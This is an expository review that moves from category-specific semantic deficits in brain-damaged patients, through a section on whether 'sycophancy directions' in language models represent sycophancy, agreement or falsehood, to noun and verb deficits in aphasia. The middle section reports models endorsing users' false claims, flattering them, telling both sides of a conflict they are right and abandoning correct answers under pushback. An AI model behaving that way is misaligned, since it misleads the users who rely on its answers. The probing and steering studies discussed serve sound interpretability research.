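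The network could also reproduce a more puzzling patient's deficit, which McCarthy and Warrington had described in 1988. He identified 94% of living things from pictures but only 33% from spoken names. For nonliving things, his scores were 98% and 89%. He could say only that a rhinoceros was an animal when he heard the word, but when he saw a picture of one he said that it was enormous, weighed over a ton and lived in Africa. McCarthy and Warrington suggested that the brain might have separate stores for each combination of category and route of access. Farah and McClelland instead cut 80% of the connections from the network's name units to its visual units, after which it scored 30% on the names of living things, 66% on the names of nonliving things and 100% on pictures of both.

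These simulations show that the theory *can* explain the deficits, but not that brains work this way. The network also relies on a doubtful ratio of 7.7 to 1 for living things. That ratio came from the dictionary task, where "functional" meant only what a thing does or what it is for. In discussing the patients, however, Farah and McClelland also count as functional the fact that a daffodil is a spring flower and questions about where an animal lives. If the students had underlined facts like these, the ratio would probably have been lower, and visual damage would have produced a smaller difference between the categories.

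### Narrower deficits and accompanying losses

Mahon and Caramazza, in *Concepts and Categories*, derive three predictions from the network and compare them with later patients.

Caramazza and Shelton's patient EW had much more difficulty naming animals than fruit and vegetables, and other patients have a selective deficit for fruit and vegetables. Deficits this narrow should not occur if knowledge of all living things is mainly visual. They are strong evidence against a division into just two kinds of knowledge, but weaker evidence against sensory theories in general, since Farah and McClelland deliberately left taste, touch and hearing out of their model.

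The network also predicts that a patient with a deficit for living things will have lost more visual than functional knowledge of them. EW had trouble with both visual questions about animals, such as whether a whale has legs, and functional ones, such as whether dogs are domestic animals, but she answered both kinds normally about other things. Interaction between the units can explain some loss of functional knowledge, but in the simulations it was always smaller than the loss of visual knowledge.

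Lastly, a patient who has lost mainly visual knowledge should do worse with living things than with nonliving things. In the network, destroying 40% or more of the visual units always affected living things more. But in 1998 Lambon Ralph and colleagues described a patient who knew less about how things look than about what they are for, and who if anything did worse with nonliving things.

Testing the second and third predictions requires comparing visual and functional questions, which may not be equally hard. If the visual questions are harder, a general weakness will look like a loss of visual knowledge. Several early patients seemed to know less about how animals look than about other facts. One of them, described by Basso and colleagues, answered visual questions at chance but got 35 of 42 functional questions right. Such results are weak evidence for either side unless the researchers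 have checked that healthy people find the two kinds of question equally hard.

In their 2003 review, Capitani and colleagues also examined which impairments occur together in patients. Of the 79 cases with enough data to be informative, 61 involved a patient who did worse with biological things and 18 a patient who did worse with artefacts. These numbers don't show how common each deficit is, since they depend on which patients researchers chose to test and report. Fewer than half of the 79 cases allowed a firm statistical and theoretical interpretation.

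From these cases, Capitani and colleagues concluded that patients can separately lose knowledge of animals, of fruit and vegetables, or of artefacts. They found no link between the category affected and the kind of knowledge lost. Both findings fit the domain-specific account better than the original sensory/functional theory.

*Neural subsystems for object knowledge* describes a patient, KR, who is hard to fit into this scheme. She couldn't name animals, whether she saw them or heard about them, but she could name other living things and objects. When asked in words, she was very bad at describing animals' physical attributes, such as the colour of an elephant. Yet she could pick out wrongly coloured animals in pictures, and she knew other facts about animals well. Her deficit therefore concerned both one category and one kind of knowledge, and it also depended on how she was asked. It was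 too narrow to be explained by a store for all knowledge of animals, since she kept so much of that knowledge, or by a store for all visual knowledge, since only animals were affected. A brain that separates kinds of knowledge within each category could produce her pattern.

### Revising the sensory theory

Defenders of the sensory theory responded by adding more kinds of knowledge. Cree and McRae (2003) asked healthy people to list the properties of many things and sorted the answers into nine types, including colour, motion, taste, sound and function. Animals scored high on visual motion, fruit and vegetables on colour and taste, and nonliving things on function. If the brain stores these types separately, losing knowledge of colour and taste could make it harder to recognise fruit and vegetables but not most animals.

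Mahon and Caramazza object that these differences distinguish one category from another, but most patients can still tell categories apart. A typical patient knows that a picture shows an animal but not which animal it is. To explain this deficit, Cree and McRae would have to show that motion, for example, distinguishes one animal from another.

Patients also provide a more direct test, because if identifying fruit and vegetables depends on colour, a patient who can no longer identify them should have lost knowledge of colour. In 2003, Samson and Pillon reported a patient with a deficit for fruit and vegetables but no disproportionate loss of colour knowledge. Other patients have lost colour knowledge without a special problem with fruit and vegetables. A defender could reasonably reply that fruit depends on colour and taste together, so losing one is not enough to cause the deficit. But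 with nine types of knowledge and no fixed rule for combining them, the theory could accommodate almost any patient.

Borgo and Shallice pointed out that people identify materials, foods such as butter or jam, and drinks largely by their sensory qualities, and reported that a deficit for living things occurred together with a deficit for these substances. Laiacona, Capitani and Caramazza (2003), in *Category-specific semantic deficits do not reflect the sensory/functional organization of the brain*, described a patient who had difficulty with living things but not with such substances. They argue that this result fits both the domain-specific account and the correlated-properties account, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

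Dissociations like this one are usually stronger evidence than losses that occur together. A patient can lose two categories because both depend on the same knowledge, or because the damage covered two neighbouring regions. In *Questioning the living/nonliving dichotomy*, Siri, Kensinger and colleagues described a man, JP, who had severe difficulty with fruit, vegetables and musical instruments. They concluded that the brain organises knowledge by properties that cut across categories. But JP had had encephalitis and surgery on his left temporal lobe, so the damage may well have been extensive. Mahon and Caramazza cite other patients who had difficulty with musical instruments or living things, but not both.

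The location of the damage is better evidence for the sensory theory. According to *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming* (Panis, Torfs and colleagues, 2017), patients with a deficit for living things typically have damage to the front and underside of both temporal lobes, where information from several senses comes together. Patients with a deficit for artefacts typically have damage to left frontal and parietal areas, which are involved in movement and touch. These patients often have trouble with body parts too, while patients with a deficit for living things often have trouble with food. The neuropsychologist Gainotti's explanation is that we learn about tools by handling them and about animals mainly by looking. This fits the typical patients well, but it doesn't explain someone like EW, whose deficit for animals did not extend to fruit and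 vegetables.

The version of the sensory theory in which kinds of knowledge interact is also hard to test by argument alone. *Minding the facts* (2000) objects that researchers had used this version to predict brain activity, although the prediction does not obviously follow from it. The paper calls for simulations. Predictions used against the theory need the same caution, because how much functional knowledge survives damage depends on how strongly the units rely on one another.

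### What would count against the domain-specific account?

In 2003, Moss and Tyler, who favour the correlated-properties account, made a similar complaint about the domain-specific account. They argued that it is so loosely specified that it can explain most patterns of data, and they challenged its defenders to say what evidence would contradict it. They also noted that most patients do somewhat badly even in the supposedly intact categories, and that brain scans usually show more activity for one category than another, rather than activity for one category alone. They doubted that any existing theory, including their own, could explain all the facts.

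Mahon and Caramazza (2003), in *There are facts…and then there are facts*, replied that some well-studied patients perform normally outside the affected category. They attributed the other cases to the untidiness of natural brain damage and added that their account does not require each domain to occupy a single region. These replies are plausible, but they make it harder to say what the account rules out. Mahon and Caramazza also suggested that the brain might separate kinds of knowledge within each domain, which would help the account explain KR but make it more like its rivals.

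They did predict that people blind from birth would have the same division by category in higher visual areas as sighted people, and that brain damage could cause a category deficit even before a child had any significant perceptual experience. The prediction about blind people is the better test, because a theory based on visual experience gives no obvious reason to expect the same division without it. Early damage is a weaker test, because if it destroyed a region that would later have stored visual knowledge, the sensory theory would also predict a deficit for living things.

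The correlated-properties account implies that the category effect should change with the severity of the damage, because shared properties support each other and distinctive ones should disappear first as damage spreads. Devlin and colleagues found that their network's predictions for deteriorating semantic memory agreed with the patient data they had. Mahon and Caramazza replied that studies comparing patients at different stages of degenerative disease had not shown that the direction of the deficit depends on its severity. However, comparing different people is a weak test of how a deficit develops in one person, and following the same patients over several years would be better.

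### Semantic similarity and the anterior temporal lobe

Later work made the correlated-properties account more specific. *Understanding What We See* (Clarke and Tyler, 2015) describes patients with damage near the front and inner side of the temporal lobe who drew objects from memory. Their drawings of nonliving things were easy to identify. Most of their animals had four legs, a tail, eyes and a horizontal body, and no one could have told which animal each drawing showed. The patients still knew the features that animals share, but had lost knowledge of the features that distinguish one animal from another.

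Clarke and Tyler connect this loss with the *perirhinal cortex*, a region in that part of the brain. They measure how confusable a thing is by the properties it shares with other things and the properties that set it apart. When healthy people named pictures in a scanner, more confusable things produced more activity in the perirhinal cortex. In patients, damage there was associated with a larger deficit in naming confusable things. Other studies found increased activity in the surrounding region when people had to identify a particular animal or object, but not when they only had to say whether it was living. Animals are on average more confusable than tools, so damage to a region that distinguishes similar things would produce a deficit for living things even if the brain had no separate store for them.

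Similarity in shape can also help recognition. Panis and colleagues note that healthy people name intact drawings of artefacts faster but fragmented drawings of natural things faster, possibly because similar shapes make it easier to fill in missing parts. They tested GA, who had difficulty with natural things after encephalitis, on outlines that grew from 10% to 100% complete. The results were consistent with a breakdown in the exchange between stored shapes and earlier stages of vision. This can't explain every patient, though. KC, who like EW had a deficit for animals, was relatively good at judging whether a pictured animal was real, so a loss of stored shapes probably didn't cause the deficit.

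Confusability explains why patients often know that something is an animal but not which one, which the original sensory theory did not explain. It accounts less well for narrow deficits. Many fruits and vegetables also resemble one another, so a patient who can no longer distinguish similar things should struggle with them as well as with animals, and EW largely did not. Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by asking patients with perirhinal damage to identify highly confusable tools and highly distinctive animals. If confusability is responsible, the patients should find it easier to recognise a camel than to tell one kind of chisel from another.

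## Does a sycophancy direction track sycophancy, agreement or falsehood?

A language model is *sycophantic* when it agrees with its user too readily or flatters them. In the standard example, a model answers a question correctly when asked neutrally, but endorses a wrong answer after the user claims to believe it. The second answer is sycophantic, but it also agrees with the user and is false, so a direction fitted to such answers could track sycophancy, agreement or falsehood. Farah and McClelland's network had a deficit for living things even though it had no unit for living things, and a direction can likewise separate sycophantic answers from others without representing sycophancy.

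### What counts as sycophancy?

Researchers use "sycophancy" for quite different behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers. Of these, 44 covered open agreement with a user's checkable errors, 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or character, and one covered subtler deference to the user, such as lowering the standard of feedback.

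They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours qualify. The reliability of a single researcher's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects got the highest average rating. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, and deferential language averaged 0.21.

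*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy more broadly, as excessive protection of the user's self-image. Its benchmark compares 11 models with people who answered the same requests for advice. The models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of answers (22% for people), avoided direct guidance in 84% (21%), and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88% (60%). The paper also tested the models on both sides of personal conflicts, and in 48% of cases they told each side that it was not in the wrong.

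The choice of definition can reverse a result. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark of yielding to factual objections, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Much of what ELEPHANT measures involves no checkable falsehood, so a direction that tracks false statements would miss it.

### Separating agreement from praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether models represent agreement and praise separately. In each item, the user states a belief and asks a question. For the question "What is 18 − 12?", the possible outcomes form a grid:

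| | Model's answer is correct | Model's answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model repeats the user's answer | Genuine agreement (user says 6, model says 6) | Sycophantic agreement (user says 5, model says 5) |
| Model gives another answer | Correct disagreement (user says 5, model says 6) | Incorrect disagreement (user says 6, model says 5) |

A model that agrees with an error may not know the answer. The researchers therefore kept a question only if the model could answer it correctly when the prompt didn't include a user's belief. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best one, and the model had to give it in at least 80% of 50 samples. The nine question sets covered arithmetic, cities, Spanish words, number comparisons and general facts.

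The researchers varied praise independently of agreement. They used many adjectives and sentence structures, and added phrases that resemble praise without being flattering, such as "perfectly adequate". A detector for a few flattering words would do badly on these controls. They also introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so calling the user brilliant for solving a subtraction problem would be excessive even when the answer was right.

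At each layer, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour. They used activations from the end of the response, with all other responses as negative examples. In Qwen3-30B, these directions separated the two kinds of agreement only moderately in layers 5 to 15, with an AUC of about 0.6 to 0.8. In layers 20 to 30, the AUC was above 0.97.

The angles between the directions changed in a similar way. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine near 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.07, and from layer 30 they moved somewhat closer again. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with each of them at every layer. The same general pattern appeared in four other models.

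In Llama 3.3 70B, the early layers separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but barely distinguished sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. They classified 58% of the sycophantic agreements and 51% of the genuine ones as sycophantic. The late layers correctly classified 93% of the sycophantic agreements and 94% of the genuine ones.

The unsteered models almost never agreed with a false claim in these sets, so the researchers must have supplied the sycophantic answers. The directions therefore come mostly from text in which an assistant agrees with a false claim, rather than from cases where the model itself did so, which limits what they can show about behaviour.

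### Steering the three behaviours

The researchers then added each direction to the activations at one layer at a time, except the genuine-agreement direction, which they subtracted because the models already agreed with nearly every correct claim. For each layer, they measured the change in the targeted behaviour and the largest change in either of the other two. The *selectivity ratio* is the first change divided by the second, or by one percentage point if the second is smaller than that. They called a layer selective if the targeted behaviour changed by at least three percentage points and the ratio was at least 3.

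| Model | Direction | Change in target (points) | Largest other change (points) | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
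| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

The changes are averages over all layers. They are good evidence that praise and agreement can vary separately, so a developer who reduces one may not have reduced the other.

The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker than it looks in the table. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly all correct claims and almost no false ones. Steering towards agreement in general could therefore raise only sycophantic agreement, and steering away from it could lower only genuine agreement, so even a single direction for agreement would have looked selective in this test.

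A harder test, using questions about common misconceptions, avoids part of this problem. Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers (sycophantic agreement) and with a true claim in 6.2% (genuine agreement). Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered sycophantic agreement to 45.3% and genuine agreement only to 6.0%. Adding the genuine direction raised genuine agreement to 9.1% and sycophantic agreement only to 50.7%. The selectivity ratios were 4.5 and 2.9. The effects are small for such strong steering, but the result of adding the genuine direction would be hard to explain with a single agreement direction.

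Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested multi-turn conversations, using directions fitted to responses from that benchmark. The sycophantic direction made the model give way 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine one. The directions differed much less in their effect on the number of times the model reversed its position, which rose by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

### Could agreement and falsehood explain the results?

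Sycophantic and genuine agreement differ in whether the model's answer is false. The filter keeps only questions the model can answer correctly. The sycophancy direction might therefore track false answers to questions the model can answer correctly, whether or not the user believes those answers.

The incorrect-disagreement cell could test this, since it contains false answers without agreement. The paper's appendix defines the cell and gives an example, but its breakdown for Llama pools all 20,000 disagreements, and the paper gives no separate results for the incorrect ones.

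If the four cells are the same size, the AUC does rule out a direction that follows falsehood alone. Such a direction would score incorrect disagreement as high as sycophantic agreement. Incorrect disagreements would make up a third of the negative examples, which would hold the AUC to about 0.83. (If the sets contained no incorrect disagreements, a falsehood detector could score 1.)

But a direction that combines agreement and falsehood could still produce the results. Suppose that agreement adds a vector **a** to the activation, a false answer adds a vector **f** at right angles to it, and nothing represents sycophancy. The average activations in the four cells, apart from a shared constant, are then:

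- sycophantic agreement: **a** + **f**
- genuine agreement: **a**
- incorrect disagreement: **f**
- correct disagreement: 0

Subtracting the average of the other three cells from each kind of agreement gives

sycophantic direction = ⅔(**a** + **f**)

genuine direction = ⅔(**a** − **f**)

and the cosine between them is

(‖**a**‖² − ‖**f**‖²) / (‖**a**‖² + ‖**f**‖²)

The cosine is 0.99 if **f** is 7% as long as **a**, and 0.07 if it is 93% as long. The early layers would then represent agreement but barely represent falsehood, and by layer 25 the two would be about equally strong. The first direction would also separate sycophantic agreement from everything else, because only sycophantic agreement has both components.

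The same assumption predicts that steering will be selective. Suppose that adding **a** makes the model more likely to repeat the user's answer, and adding **f** makes it more likely to give a false one. Adding the sycophantic direction then has two effects, which both increase agreement when the user is wrong but oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement changes little. Subtracting the genuine-agreement direction lowers agreement with correct claims and leaves agreement with false ones almost unchanged.

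Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed each behaviour's directions from the activations and checked whether they could still detect the other behaviours. They could in late layers, and they took this as further evidence that the model represents the behaviours separately. But **a** + **f** and **a** − **f** are at right angles when **a** and **f** are equally long, so removing one would leave the other intact. When they removed a behaviour's own directions, detection of that behaviour fell to chance, but this was almost guaranteed because they scored the activations along a direction they had just removed.

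Agreement and falsehood, which a model would need to represent anyway, can account for the main findings. This evidence doesn't rule out that the model also represents sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty or deception.

Steering results therefore show that developers can change one kind of agreement more than the other, but not what the direction represents. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering at a strength of 2 cut sycophantic agreement to 9%, while agreement with correct statements of hard facts stayed at 72%. Yet the steering direction overlapped almost equally with the activation patterns for sycophantic and factual agreement (the ratio of the two overlaps was between 0.90 and 0.97). One possible explanation is that the model's knowledge also supports agreement with a fact, so the same steering has less effect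 on it.

Directions with different labels can also have similar effects. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering with directions for doubtful or scrutinising personas achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that came from steering against the sycophancy direction itself, although the persona directions were largely independent of it.

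### Prompts that would decide

To separate the explanations, researchers could score the existing sycophancy direction on new kinds of prompt without refitting it. *Deference* here means that the model gives way because of what the user believes or wants to hear.

| User | Model | If the direction combines agreement and falsehood | If it follows deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 18 − 12 is 5 | Says 5 | High | High |
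| Believes it is 6 | Says 6 | Middle | Low |
| Believes it is 6 | Says 5 | Middle | Low |
| Believes it is 4 | Says 5 | Middle | Low |
| States no belief | Says 5 | Middle | Low |
| Knows it is 6, but asks the model to pretend it is 5 | Says 5 | High | Low |
| Loves a poem the model has just criticised | Reverses its verdict | Middle | High |

The researchers' data may already include the incorrect disagreements in the third row. The most useful comparison is between how much the score rises when an agreeing answer becomes false and how much it rises when a disagreeing answer becomes false. If the increases are equal, falsehood and agreement are enough to explain the scores. If the first is larger, the score may reflect deference, or it may reflect the *user* being wrong, which also differs between the cells. The case where the user believes 4 helps separate these explanations, because the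 user's claim and the model's answer are both false but the model has not agreed.

The last two rows separate deference from the combination of agreement and falsehood. In the pretence, the model repeats a false answer without deferring to anyone's belief. A model may not treat a pretence as a falsehood, so researchers would need to check this first. In the poem example, the model defers although neither verdict is strictly false. A direction that scores low on the poem example might still be useful for catching factual errors, but researchers should label it as a direction for that purpose.

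### False claims in other sycophancy tests

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds falsehood into its sycophancy data even more directly. In each pair of examples, the user applies the same pressure and the assistant gives the same reply. Only the truth of the claim differs, and the example with the false claim is labeled "sycophantic". This controls for the wording of the reply, but a probe that detects agreement with false claims, or just false claims, could score perfectly.

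*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared sycophancy with lying in 12 models. The sycophancy direction was the difference in means between prompts in which the user states a wrong answer and ones with a correct answer. The lying direction came from comparing false statements with true ones. The two directions had cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81 in individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes trained on the sycophancy data also distinguished false statements from true ones, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth.

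This is good evidence that a model represents a false claim in much the same way whether a user believes it or it simply appears in the prompt. It is poor evidence that the direction represents sycophancy, because Pandey took the activations before the model had answered and compared users who were wrong with users who were right. The comparison did not depend on whether the model went on to agree with a user who was wrong.

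Pandey's interventions support the same reading. Removing the "sycophancy" direction from Gemma 2 27B raised sycophantic agreement from 10.5% to 100%. Disabling the heads shared by the two tasks in Gemma 2 2B raised it from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts hardly changed. These increases make sense if the direction represents the user being wrong, because a model without that signal should object less often. "The user's claim is false" would therefore be a better label than "sycophancy".

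Pandey found a direction by contrasting agreement and disagreement with contested claims that have no correct answer. This direction was nearly at right angles to the one for factual correctness, so the factual direction is unlikely to represent agreeing with users in general.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that a sycophancy direction doesn't just track falsehood. The study examined models that first answered correctly, then either kept or abandoned the answer when the user expressed doubt. The directions derived from these cases overlapped only slightly with known directions for truthfulness. Steering selected heads in Llama 3.2 3B reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%, but the accuracy of its first answers stayed at about 51%.

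This design comes closer to measuring deference, because the user expresses doubt in both groups and the model's response differs. Its probes reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma 3 4B, but they may have used an easier cue. In the paper's example, the sycophantic reply opens by praising the user's question and apologising, while the other politely maintains the model's answer. A text-only baseline would show how much of the accuracy comes from apologies. The steering result is harder to attribute to wording, because the model's second answers also became more accurate.

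Pandey may therefore disagree with Genadi and colleagues mostly because their datasets differ. Contrasting true and false claims will produce a direction related to truth, while contrasting firm and retracted answers can produce one related to retraction. Both can reasonably be called "sycophancy" directions, given how researchers use the word.

### Other things that vary with sycophancy

A probe may also detect whether the user has expressed a belief. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate their data. It added a false user belief to a question to produce a sycophantic response, and answered the question without that belief to produce a non-sycophantic one. A probe could separate many of these examples by detecting the belief in the prompt. The researchers used their probe to select about 3% of the neurons in certain layers of Gemma 2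 2B for retraining. After retraining, the model's rate of sycophantic answers fell from 91% to 50% on one test but rose from 50% to 80% on a test about politics. A cue specific to the training prompts could explain these mixed results, although the retraining itself might also be responsible.

The grammatical person of the stated belief also matters. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions with prompts that endorsed a wrong answer. The models agreed with a plain "I believe" statement in 63.7% of cases on average. First-person statements produced 13.6% more sycophancy on average than equivalent statements about what someone else believes, while claims of expertise made little difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, first- and third-person prompts also produced clearly separate groups of activations. If sycophantic examples contain more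 first-person beliefs than the others, a difference-in-means direction will partly represent grammatical person. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided this by using the same form of statement in all four cells.

Uncertainty is a less obvious correlate of sycophancy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that Llama 70B changed its answer to match the user's in 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident or its original answer was correct. Naturally occurring examples of sycophancy will therefore include many questions the model was unsure about. Filtering out questions the model can't answer reduces this problem, but its confidence can still vary among the rest.

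Small data sets can also produce directions that don't track any stable property. Activations have so many dimensions that a direction fitted to a few hundred examples can separate them well even if the labels are random. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* argues that earlier steering studies, including one by Vennemeyer and colleagues, did not report the control needed to detect this overfitting. The criticism applies less to the main detection results of Vennemeyer and colleagues, which came from thousands of examples and included a baseline with random labels.

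Sycophancy may also depend on warmth. In preliminary experiments posted on an online forum, researchers derived directions for emotions from short stories and used them to steer Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. A direction for happiness, love and pride increased sycophancy in both models, as did a "compliance" direction for approval-seeking and people-pleasing. When the researchers removed the part of the compliance direction shared with positive emotion, the remainder *reduced* sycophancy. The positive-emotion direction still increased it after they removed the part shared with compliance. A language model wrote the 100 test scenarios and another judged the answers, so the experiment needs repeating on other data. If the result holds, the compliance direction increased sycophancy because it overlapped with positive emotion, and someone who tested only the original direction would have wrongly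 attributed the effect to approval-seeking.

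## Do noun and verb deficits reflect grammar, meaning or imageability?

Sycophantic and ordinary answers often differ in truth as well as in deference. The nouns and verbs used to test patients also differ in more than one way. In a typical test, a patient with *aphasia*, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke, names what pictures show. The nouns name objects and the verbs name actions, so a patient who can say "axe" but not "chopping" may have trouble with verbs or with actions. The verbs are also less *imageable*, meaning that healthy people rate them as harder to picture. Caramazza (2006), in *Nouns, Verbs, Objects and Actions*, adds that nouns tend to stand for entities and verbs for relations. Any of these differences could produce low scores on verbs.

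The grammatical distinction is separate from all of them. The noun "madness" names no object, and the verb "exist" names no action. A word counts as a noun or a verb because of where it can stand in a sentence and which endings it takes. A patient with a purely grammatical deficit should therefore have trouble with one class whatever its words mean.

### One patient with two opposite deficits

In 1991 Caramazza and Hillis described two patients whose verb deficits depended on whether they spoke or wrote. HW did worse with verbs than nouns when naming pictures aloud but not when writing the names, while SJD did worse with verbs only in writing. If either patient had lost the meanings of verbs, the deficit should have appeared in both speech and writing. Caramazza and Hillis concluded that the brain stores the spoken and written forms of words separately, and marks words as nouns or verbs in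 each store.

But both patients were worse with verbs, which may simply be harder. Hillis and Caramazza (1995), in *Representation of Grammatical Categories of Words in the Brain*, answered this objection with the case of EBA, a woman who had had two strokes.

| Task | Nouns correct | Verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name pictures aloud | 12% | 72% |
| Match spoken words to pictures | 100% | 100% |
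| Match written words to pictures | 98% | 43% |
| Read words aloud | 9% | 33% |

EBA was much worse with nouns in speech and much worse with verbs in reading comprehension. HW had earlier named one of the picture sets used with EBA, getting 53% of the nouns and 20% of the verbs right. EBA got about 10% of the nouns and 70% of the verbs right on that set, so one class being harder to name can't explain both results.

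The scores for reading aloud suggest that EBA had two separate faults. She could not sound out unfamiliar words, so to read a word aloud she had to recognise its written form and then retrieve its spoken form. If these steps fail independently, she should read 43% × 72% = 31% of verbs and 98% × 12% = 12% of nouns. The actual scores were 33% and 9%.

Sometimes EBA could say a word as a verb but not as a noun. When she tried to read the noun "comb", she answered, "It's used to comb your hair". Hillis and Caramazza therefore gave her definitions of 16 words whose noun and verb meanings are unrelated. She produced "shed" for what dogs and cats do with their heavy coats, but not for a small building where people keep tools. She found 75% of the words from the verb definitions and 19% from the noun definitions. Two healthy people did slightly better with the noun definitions, so the verb definitions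 were not simply easier. Trouble with pronunciation can't explain the result either, because each word sounds the same as a noun and as a verb.

EBA's results don't establish that her damage followed grammar, even though she clearly understood the words she could not say, and low imageability can't explain why she did worse on nouns, which were more imageable than the verbs. Caramazza's 2006 lecture includes a diagram of another possibility, a *disconnection* between word meanings and word forms. Suppose the meanings of objects are intact but have lost their links to spoken words, while the meanings of actions have kept theirs. EBA would then understand "shed" in both senses but be able to say only the verb. Which words she could say would depend on their meanings, even though the damage was to the links and not to the meanings themselves.

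*Noun-verb dissociation in aphasia* (Crepaldi, Aggujaro and colleagues, 2006) also objects that the grammatical account involves needless repetition. On that account, the brain must record a word's class four times, for speaking, listening, reading and writing, although people use the same grammatical knowledge in all four.

### Imageability and sensory knowledge

Bird, Howard and Franklin (2000) argued that noun and verb deficits both come from meaning, but for different reasons. They explained many verb deficits by imageability, since patients with aphasia often have trouble with less imageable words and the verbs in most tests are less imageable than the nouns. Imageability could not explain noun deficits, so they extended the sensory/functional theory of living things to cover them. On their account, sensory knowledge matters most for animals, less for artefacts and least for actions.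 A patient who loses it will therefore do worse with nouns than verbs, and worse with animals than tools.

The effect of imageability is large. *The behavioural patterns and neural correlates of concrete and abstract verb processing* reports that 48 patients with aphasia scored about 83% on a synonym test with concrete verbs and 59% with abstract ones. Grammar can't explain this difference, because all the words were verbs.

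Alyahya, Halai and colleagues (2018), in *Noun and verb processing in aphasia*, asked 48 patients to name 32 nouns and 32 verbs from pictures, matched on imageability, frequency, familiarity, age of acquisition, length and picture complexity. On average, the patients named 17.5 of the nouns and 18.4 of the verbs, and the difference was not significant. On 18 nouns and 18 verbs that were not matched, the same patients averaged 10.2 and 8.9, showing the usual disadvantage for verbs.

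Alyahya and colleagues also compared each patient's naming of nouns and verbs on the matched pictures. Two patients named significantly more verbs than nouns, and none did the reverse. With 48 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about two such results. The matched nouns still named objects and the verbs actions, so this is evidence against a general effect of either grammar or action meaning.

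The study is weaker evidence about rare patients, because Alyahya and colleagues did not select people with noun or verb deficits, and 32 items of each kind are few enough to miss a real deficit in a single patient. We also can't attribute the removal of the verb disadvantage to imageability alone, since the unmatched words also differed in familiarity, frequency, length and age of acquisition. Imageability was the only significant predictor of which pictures the patients could name, but the analysis explained just 4% of the variation between items.

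Crepaldi and colleagues instead started with 16 Italian patients who were selectively bad at naming actions. They replaced the pictures with pairs of sentences such as "Mary likes to converse" and "Mary likes the conversation", and asked the patients to supply the missing noun or verb in the second sentence. The nouns and verbs were equally imageable. Only two of the 16 still did worse with verbs.

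This result fits the imageability account. But because "converse" and "conversation" describe the same event, the sentences removed the difference between objects and actions as well as the difference in imageability. They also removed the need to work out what action a still picture shows. Any of these changes could explain why the deficit disappeared in 14 patients. The other two patients are harder for Bird and colleagues to explain, because losing knowledge about actions should affect "conversation" as much as "converse". Crepaldi and colleagues concluded that at least some patients have a deficit for verbs as words.

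Shapiro and Caramazza criticised the sensory/functional theory in 2001. Besides the existing objections over living things, they pointed to patients such as EBA, whose deficits did not seem to involve meaning. Bird and colleagues replied the same year that noun-verb differences reflected meaning. On their view, a patient who still does worse with verbs when the nouns and verbs are matched for imageability may have lost functional knowledge, which the meanings of action words depend on most.

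That reply makes the theory easier to test, because it links noun and verb deficits to deficits for particular kinds of noun. *Are verbs like inanimate objects?* (Bi, Han and colleagues, 2005) describes a patient, ZBL, who named 76% of actions and 44% of objects on one set of pictures, and 80% and 37% on another. If he had lost sensory knowledge, he should have had particular trouble with animals. Instead, he did better with animals than with artefacts, both when naming pictures and when answering questions about them.

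Lost sensory knowledge may cause some noun deficits, but ZBL is good evidence that it doesn't cause all of them. Damasio and Tranel reported a patient in 1993 who was bad at naming animals and fruit but named tools about as well as actions, which is close to what Bird and colleagues would expect. Someone who tested that patient only with pictures of animals and actions could easily have recorded a noun deficit.

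### "The judges" and "he judges"

Naming a picture takes one word and very little grammar. To test grammar more directly, researchers asked patients to change the endings of words that can be either nouns or verbs. A patient might complete "This is a guide; these are ___" and "These people guide; this person ___". The answer is "guides" both times, so if the patient does better on one than the other, the word's sound and spelling can't explain why.

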